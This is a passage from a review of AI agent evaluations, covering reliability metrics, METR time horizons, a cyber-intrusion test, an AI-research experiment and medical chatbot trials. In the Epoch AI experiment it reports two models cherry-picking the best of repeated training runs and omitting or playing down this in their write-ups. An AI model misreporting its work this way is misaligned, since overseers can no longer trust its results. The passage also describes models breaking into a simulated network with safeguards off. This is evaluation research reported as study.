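where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 50%, pass^3 is 25% and pass^4 is zero. Programmers often use the opposite measure, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That makes sense when a computer can test each attempt and keep the one that works, but a customer whose booking the agent has just cancelled by mistake gets little comfort from it.

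Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a pass^8 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 1.7%. In the original experiments, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part was below 25%. The customer's instructions and the database were the same in every attempt, so results varied only because the two language models worded the conversation differently each time.

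GPT-4o is long out of date, but researchers still use the test and have extended it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses it to study how errors accumulate over a conversation. *CAST* (2026) uses pass^*k* to evaluate a method for training more reliable agents, including on a version of the test with telecom and telehealth customers. The latest release, τ³-bench, adds banking and spoken conversations.

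*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. For the two invented agents, this gives 100% and 36%. A high ratio doesn't imply a high success rate, because an agent that solves only one task in a hundred, but solves it every time, also gets 100%.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

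P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is 50%, and METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

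GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 3.6 months. If each minute of human work counts as one step in the simple model, GPT-5 succeeds at 99.5% of steps and a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at 99.97%, so a static test of single steps would show a gain of about half a percentage point.

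That calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder only because they have more steps, which METR's data don't fully support. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If only the number of steps mattered, an agent that completes 95% of 2-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

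Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) would be at least 33% on these tasks, whereas an agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.4%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If failures came at a constant rate, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to 13 hours at 80% and to 35 minutes at 99%.

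The trend in these horizons is more certain than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR describes them as much cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data. Part of that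 gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from general capability scores.

METR's latest results show the same split. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

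### A hardened network and an unknown training method

Two recent tests show how much depends on whether an agent can see its mistakes. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike the 32-step network, it has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but they rule out the idea that small errors must wreck any long task.

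AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The network also had no active defenders. An agent that tried a wrong password learned at once that it had failed and could try something else with almost no consequences. If someone had been watching the network, a failed attempt could have ended the attack.

Research gives an agent much less help of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

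On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15% after the researchers corrected for the fact that Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains from repeated runs. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Training involves chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically look about one and a half standard deviations better than average. The models' written reasoning shows that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Anyone who built on these write-ups would start from an uncorrected error, so a person has to check all of the work.

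This was one task, and a hard one, since few human researchers could match a chosen published result on demand. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and METR (2026) saw related problems in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

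A lack of ideas was only part of the problem in Epoch AI's experiment. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, yet still fell short of its result. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score. Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly.

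## What is lost when information passes through a patient

In nearly all the tests described so far, the agent that gathered the information also gave the answer that researchers scored. A person who asks a chatbot about a headache adds two steps, deciding what to tell it and then what to make of the reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

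*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured what is lost in these two steps. The trial was run from the University of Oxford with 1,298 members of the British public.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a clot in the lungs and a bleed around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). Each scenario described the person's symptoms, daily life and medical history, along with some irrelevant details. The doctors revised the texts until they agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key.

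The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. Control participants could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone chose one of five levels of care and named the medical conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was in the key.

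The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios with no person in between. The last row of the table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition (%) | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | – |
| Model alone picks the right level of care (%) | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | – |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to the user (%) | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | – |
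| Relevant conditions in a participant's final answer | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate somewhere in the mid-forties in percentage terms.

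The chatbots made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. But there was less accuracy to lose here, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. Someone who followed Llama 3's own recommendation exactly would still have gone to the wrong place in about half of cases.

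The evidence that chatbot users did no better than the control group is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. The rule for scoring medical conditions favours long lists because it doesn't penalise wrong answers, so some of the control group's lead could come from people writing down more of what they found. The rule also helps a model that answers alone, because it can easily name many conditions. The choice of care doesn't have this problem because it has a single right answer.

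### From the scenario to the final answer

The table shows roughly where information was lost. Models given the whole scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with a participant, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and only about a third of participants put one in their final answer. So more of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition than before. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice what participants actually scored.

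To see what went wrong in the first step, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. With a sample of 30, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

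One participant given the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details about their location and frequency, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The chatbot suggested indigestion. Other participants asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little room to bring up anything else. One deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

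The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Two others focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, "Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, in the other. In one conversation, the model advised a participant in Britain to call part of a US telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

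In the second step, participants had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have left the share at 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Two participants explained their choices by treating the chatbot as a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

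A doctor who worked on the trial adds in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it came up. This seems plausible when a long reply lists several conditions in the same tone. But it is hard to judge how well a chatbot communicates. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored twelve of the trial's conversations with a tool adapted from one for assessing doctors. When a model failed to reply, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other for hostile behaviour.

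### Two accounts of the same haemorrhage

In the trial's best-known result, two participants with the same scenario, the subarachnoid haemorrhage, described their symptoms to GPT-4o. One reported a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, fluids and painkillers. The other reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room because the cause might be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

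Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent replies to similar messages. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the reason for such changes isn't known. Part of the explanation may be that only the second message contained the most telling finding in the scenario. A sudden headache that is the worst of a person's life is the classic sign of a bleed around the brain, so a doctor would also be more alarmed by the second message.

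But a doctor who received the first message would ask how the headache had started. She would also worry about meningitis, which can cause a stiff neck and sensitivity to light without a bleed. GPT-4o's reply gave a harmless explanation and included no question about the onset, although the participant could have answered one from the scenario. The exchange failed at both steps, because the participant didn't know that "suddenly" mattered and GPT-4o didn't prompt for that detail, though it could evidently recognize its importance.

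### Matched exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the participants' results. The first test used the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who used that model. The MedQA score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. MedQA scores and participants' results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

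The missing correlation may be partly due to noise, because the question sets were small, with only 6 questions for tinnitus and 10 for the haemorrhage. A model with a long-run accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 16 points on six questions, which can hide a correlation. The comparison is also mostly between medical conditions rather than between models. It shows that a high score on gallstone questions doesn't mean that people with gallstones will get good help, but three models are too few to show whether MedQA ranks models correctly for use by patients.

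The limited evidence on whether the best model alone is also the best with users isn't encouraging. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when tested without users, Command R+ most often mentioned a relevant condition to users, and GPT-4o's users most often listed relevant conditions in the end. The leads of Command R+ and GPT-4o are small enough that they could be due to chance.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar result outside medicine. People answered 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, by talking to one of two models. A model's accuracy when it worked alone did not predict the accuracy of people working with it, in subjects that included mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

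For the second test, Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with users simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated users did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

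To see whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for the ten scenarios. The line's slope, called the regression coefficient, is the number of points by which real users' accuracy rises for each extra point of simulated users' accuracy.

| Model consulted | Level of care | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
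| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Bean and colleagues call the simulation weakly predictive for the level of care and unrelated to the real results for conditions. Their judgment about conditions is fair, but the one about the level of care is probably a little harsh, because a low coefficient doesn't always mean poor prediction. Suppose real users scored 60% wherever simulated users scored 100%, and 27% wherever simulated users scored zero. The simulation would then predict the real results perfectly, but the coefficient would be only 0.33. If the margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals over ten scenarios, the correlations for the level of care are about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and even a high correlation would not have shown that real users would do so much worse than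 simulated ones.

Simulated users inflate agents' scores in other fields too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the usual simulated customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test, with 451 people playing the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. Better simulations may be possible. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of their real conversations, which raised its correlation with real results on new questions by more than 20 points, though this approach still requires a trial with people first.

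### Scripts, old models and the control group

Participants in the trial received £2.25 to act out made-up scenarios. Ethan Goh, who leads a research group on AI evaluation at Stanford, said in an article carried by The Star that people may ask about such scenarios differently from how they ask about their own health. A person in real pain has more reason to read the reply closely and can answer questions that a script doesn't cover.

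The script also made the task easier in one respect, because doctors had already written down the relevant facts, much as the writer of an exam vignette does. A real patient has to notice those facts first. Participants still left some of them out, and users do the same in real conversations. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) reports incomplete context and leading questions from users in a collection of 11,000 health conversations with chatbots. So acting can't fully explain the incomplete messages, though it may have changed how common they were.

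Dropouts are unlikely to explain the results. Between 20 and 30 people left each group after starting, with no sign that the chatbots drove them away. A larger weakness in the design is that no group had to answer without help. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), 5,000 US adults assessed written cases before and after an internet search. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses but didn't improve their choice of care. The Oxford control group may therefore have gained a little from searching, and the trial can't show whether the chatbots made people perform worse than they would have unaided or just helped less than a search engine.

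The strongest objection is that the models are old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o they used. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that newer models are significantly better at health questions. But greater medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, since the old models already scored about 95% when they had all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to get more of those facts from the user, or explain its answer so that the user picks the right condition.

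The doctor writing for Gavi answers that studies of newer chatbots used for triage suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, in which ChatGPT Health directed more than half of the emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. But the study used written cases without human users, so it doesn't test communication with patients. Its result is also in dispute, since *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the format of the test.

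### Chatbots that ask first

In a 1975 outpatient study cited by Hua and colleagues, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Doctors get that history by asking for it, and Bean argues that chatbots should do the same instead of leaving users to write the perfect question. OpenAI says its current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version.

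A question may come too late in a reply to help. Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT that they were throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. The reply explained food poisoning, recommended fluids and bland food, and listed warning signs before asking four questions, one of them about major medical conditions. A patient with diabetes who had skipped her insulin might have stopped reading by then, even though her vomiting could be a sign of serious danger.

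In July 2026, the same researchers tested three models close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four scripted cases that opened with vague messages of this kind. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added an instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, none of the 12 first replies did this. All 12 asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, compared with 8 without the instruction.

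The instruction did less to improve what the models asked. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Some early advice is harmless, and even without the instruction, the models corrected the patient's dangerous plans, such as going to sleep, in 8 of 9 instances. The experiment used only four cases with one run of each, so it shows that the habit persists in newer models but not how common it is.

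In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested the value of asking questions on a far larger scale, with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned agents. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four had to keep asking questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For 517 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, physicians judged whether the agent's top five possible diagnoses included it.

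The four agents that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. If this is a relative gain, which fits the reported significance levels, accuracy was roughly 75% versus 59%. Two of the four followed the standard questions that medical students learn and two chose their own, but the difference between these pairs was not statistically significant. Physicians who read the same conversations included the right diagnosis less often than the agents did, though they could not ask questions themselves.

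This is good evidence that asking more questions reduces the first loss, between patient and model, even with a model as old as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The size of the gain for people at the start of an illness is less certain. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some had lived with a chronic illness for years and would have known which symptoms to mention.

*SymptomAI* doesn't address the second loss, because the researchers scored the agent's list rather than what the user believed after reading it. Studies that survey users have mostly asked whether they were satisfied. The agent in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary chatbot, and users found it more helpful. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who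 used a structured agent more often felt prepared for their appointment and confident about what to ask. Feeling prepared has some value, but it doesn't show that users were correctly informed, since the participant who trusted a chatbot because it seemed confident presumably felt well informed too.

A trial in China came closer to repeating the Oxford comparison. Its registry record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, lists a target of 6,360 members of the public. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care, then consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Because participants answered before and after, the trial can separate what a chatbot adds from what people already knew, which the Oxford trial could not. It finished in July 2025, and the record contains no results.

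## How interactive tests are built and what their simulations distort

Repeating the Oxford trial for every new model would be slow and expensive, so most researchers test agents on simulated cases. Whoever builds the simulation has to decide how the simulated patient answers, what result to return for a test that no real doctor ordered, and which diagnoses count as correct. Each of these decisions can raise or lower a score without any change in the agent.

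### SDBench and its gatekeeper

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is a good example of an interactive test because its designers explain most of their decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it from 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss a puzzling patient whose diagnosis later became known.

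The agent first reads two or three sentences about a patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and a hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 56.9%. The agent can then ask questions, order tests or end the case by giving a diagnosis. It must name specific tests, such as a complete blood count, rather than ask for "blood work".

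Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the whole case file, including the final diagnosis. It answers only what the agent asks, following rules that physicians helped to write. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If a finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the agent orders the exact test for it.

This removes much of the help that a vignette gives, but not all of it. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, says in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", but SDBench cases still open with one. The summary for the man in Argentina includes his hematocrit, which its writer selected from all his laboratory results. The gatekeeper also answers questions about symptoms in clinical language, so an agent never has to work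 out what a patient means by "sort of tight, here". The Oxford trial showed how much information can be lost at that step.

### Why "not available" was a clue

A published case doesn't contain everything an agent might ask about. In early trials with doctors and models, a significant fraction of requests were for details or tests missing from the file. The gatekeeper at first answered these with "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply showed agents when a request departed from what the real doctors had done, and discouraged other reasonable ways of working through the case.

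The invented patient with chest discomfort shows how strong such a clue can be. Suppose that 98% of published files on heart attacks contain a troponin result, but only half of the files on acid reflux do. "Not available" is then 25 times as likely with reflux as with a heart attack, and it lowers the probability of a heart attack from 20% to 1%. An actual negative result would lower it only to 3%.

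The designers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result whenever the file had none. The invented findings have to fit the rest of the case, and the agent can't tell them from real ones. DynamicDx, the video benchmark described earlier, fills the gaps in its charts for the same reason. Inventing results also keeps agents from wasting turns by asking again for unavailable tests, which several models did in the chest-pain benchmark.

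Invented results can introduce a different distortion. Nori and colleagues describe them as what the test would likely have shown, but real tests often show something unlikely. In the chest-pain example, 70% of heart attack patients and 20% of reflux patients have pain on exertion. A gatekeeper that always gave the most likely answer would say yes for every heart attack and no for every case of reflux. The troponin test would then never be wrong, and asking about exertion would separate the two conditions perfectly, although in reality the answer provides only 0.13 of the 0.72 bits needed.

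How much this distorts SDBench results depends on how often agents request information that the published case doesn't include and how typical the invented results are. A designer could reduce the problem by drawing each result at random from measured rates, so that 30% of simulated heart attack patients have no pain on exertion. But many rare diseases lack good measurements of these rates, and the designer would have to draw results together when they depend on each other.

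A gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis might also give it away. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but after discussion they judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. Finding no leaks in 508 responses is still compatible with a true leak rate of 0.6%. Doctors in the study made about 14 requests per case. At that leak rate, with one response per request, up to 8% of cases could contain a leak. The review was also less suited to finding results that are too typical, since each one looks normal on its own.

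### The judge and the price list

A third model, o3, scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. Four or five counts as correct, and four means the agent identified the core disease and treatment would stay largely the same. Naming an unrelated disease alongside the right one lowers the score to three, so agents, unlike participants in the Oxford trial, can't gain by listing many possibilities.

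In-house physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the most accurate AI system and half from doctors, and disagreed with the judge on five (4.5%). In four of these, the judge had been too strict. The regrading gives no sign that the judge, o3, was generous to diagnoses from the AI system, which also ran on o3. The error rate is small, but it could matter when two AI systems are only a few points apart.

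SDBench also charges the agent for its investigation. Each physician visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions and examination findings before the agent orders a test. A program translates the tests into standard billing codes and looks up their 2023 prices at a large US health system. When no code fits, a language model estimates the price.

These prices discourage an agent from ordering every available scan, but they leave out waiting time and risks to the patient. Additional questions within a visit are also free, although they would take up a real doctor's time. An agent tuned to SDBench can therefore benefit from questioning patients at length before it orders anything. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system does ask for more background before choosing tests. This may be good medical practice, but the prices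 also encourage it.

### MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them, up to three per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. A fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In one version, the panel also sees the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel them.

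In the best-known example of what this adds, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model raised the possibility of poisons available inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked the patient whether he had swallowed hand sanitiser, and he admitted it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

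The panel deserves credit for thinking of the question, which is the hard part. But the answer came from a gatekeeper that had been given the diagnosis and had no reason to hide it. A real patient who had been secretly drinking sanitiser on a ward might well deny it, and the doctor would then have to order the blood test on suspicion alone to find out.

SDBench's first results appeared in 2025, and a revised study followed in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The table combines results from both. The 2026 prices come from 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

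| Version | Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Average cost per case ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Doctors without references | 19.9 | 2,963 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 49.3 | 2,745 |
| 2025 | o3 | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9 | 4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5 | 7,184 |
| 2026 | Doctors with references | 36.1 | 4,725 |
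| 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.9 | 8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, on a budget | 80.9 | 2,241 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2 | 5,430 |

These scores are evidence against a general claim that language models can't investigate a case. o3 and GPT-5 each solved almost four in five very difficult cases with a short prompt and no panel. They started with a few sentences about each case and had to request all other information.

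The panel mainly lowers costs. With a budget, it cut o3's spending by 70% and GPT-5's by 73% while accuracy rose by one or two points. Without a budget, it raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.3 points, or about 13 of the 304 cases, but o3's 3.3-point gain was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain in 2025 was 11 points. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) likewise reports that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models. The 29-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 fits this, although GPT-5 alone did hardly better than o3.

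By the prices in the table, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO in *Science*, which scored 83.2%, cost 15% more than the doctors did. The version with a budget cost less than half as much as the doctors. Reuters reports that investigations cost less when MAI-DxO plans them than when doctors do, but this is true only of the budget version. Moving from that version to the more accurate one adds $3,189 per patient and solves 2.3 more cases per hundred, or almost $140,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

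Memorization of the published cases probably doesn't explain the 2025 results. The designers set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished building the system, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. The training data of newer models may include more of the cases, so this check will have to be repeated with newer cases.

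### Generalists with specialists' cases

In Microsoft's headline comparison from 2025, MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the 21 doctors who took part, but the gap changes a lot with the conditions. The doctors were all generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. The best doctor got 41% of the cases right.

The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines or any other outside source, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. This was a sensible precaution, but it also took away the textbooks and guidelines that doctors normally use for an unfamiliar disease. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (Mercer, 2026) reports that doctors in the 2026 study scored 22% without references and 36% with them. MAI-DxO's score was nearly four times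 the first figure and 2.3 times the second.

The *Science* study also included 325 cases that were more ordinary, drawn from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of real emergency department records. On these, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%, so it was 1.7 times as accurate. The study's abstract, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), describes the doctors in both comparisons as generalist physicians, although emergency specialists would be the natural comparison for the hospital records. The 33.5-point lead is still large, and it is more relevant to everyday medicine than the fourfold figure because the cases are more ordinary.

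The doctors scored low on the journal's cases partly because SDBench gave them no way to refer patients. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, as Nori and colleagues point out. In SDBench, a doctor who knew which specialist the patient needed would get no credit unless she also named the disease. The study didn't include specialists or hospital teams, so it can't show whether MAI-DxO would beat the people who normally diagnose such patients.

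The other serious limitation is that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so an agent can't raise a false alarm about a healthy person in the test. In an invented example, one in 1,000 patients with a common symptom has a rare disease. An agent detects the disease in 83% of those who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 2% of the others. About 96% of the patients it diagnoses with the disease would not have it, and SDBench's score would not reflect this.

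The emergency cases only partly fix the problem. All 325 patients had been admitted to hospital, but most people who come to an emergency department go home. To test whether an agent stops investigating when it should, researchers would need to add many patients who turned out to have nothing serious.

### Paper patients and the reward for thoroughness

Medical examiners had run into several of these problems decades earlier. In the 1960s, they began using patient management problems, which simulated a patient on paper. The candidate read the opening of a case, chose questions, examinations and tests from a long printed list, and revealed each result by rubbing off a coating or developing invisible ink. In branching versions, each choice also determined which part of the case came next.

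Examiners usually gave each choice positive or negative points and added them up, which rewarded thoroughness over skill. Suppose 30 items on the list are worth one point each. A beginner who works through all of them scores 30, while an expert who recognises the disease after eight scores eight. Experienced doctors often did no better than trainees on these problems, and sometimes did worse. The printed list also reminded candidates of tests they would not have thought of on their own, much as the options do in a multiple-choice question. Examiners had largely given up on the format by about 1990.

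EviMed's coverage rate and the pass rate in *KlinikeBench* reward thoroughness in much the same way. SDBench does so less, because agents must think of their own questions and the score depends on the diagnosis and the price.

### Case specificity

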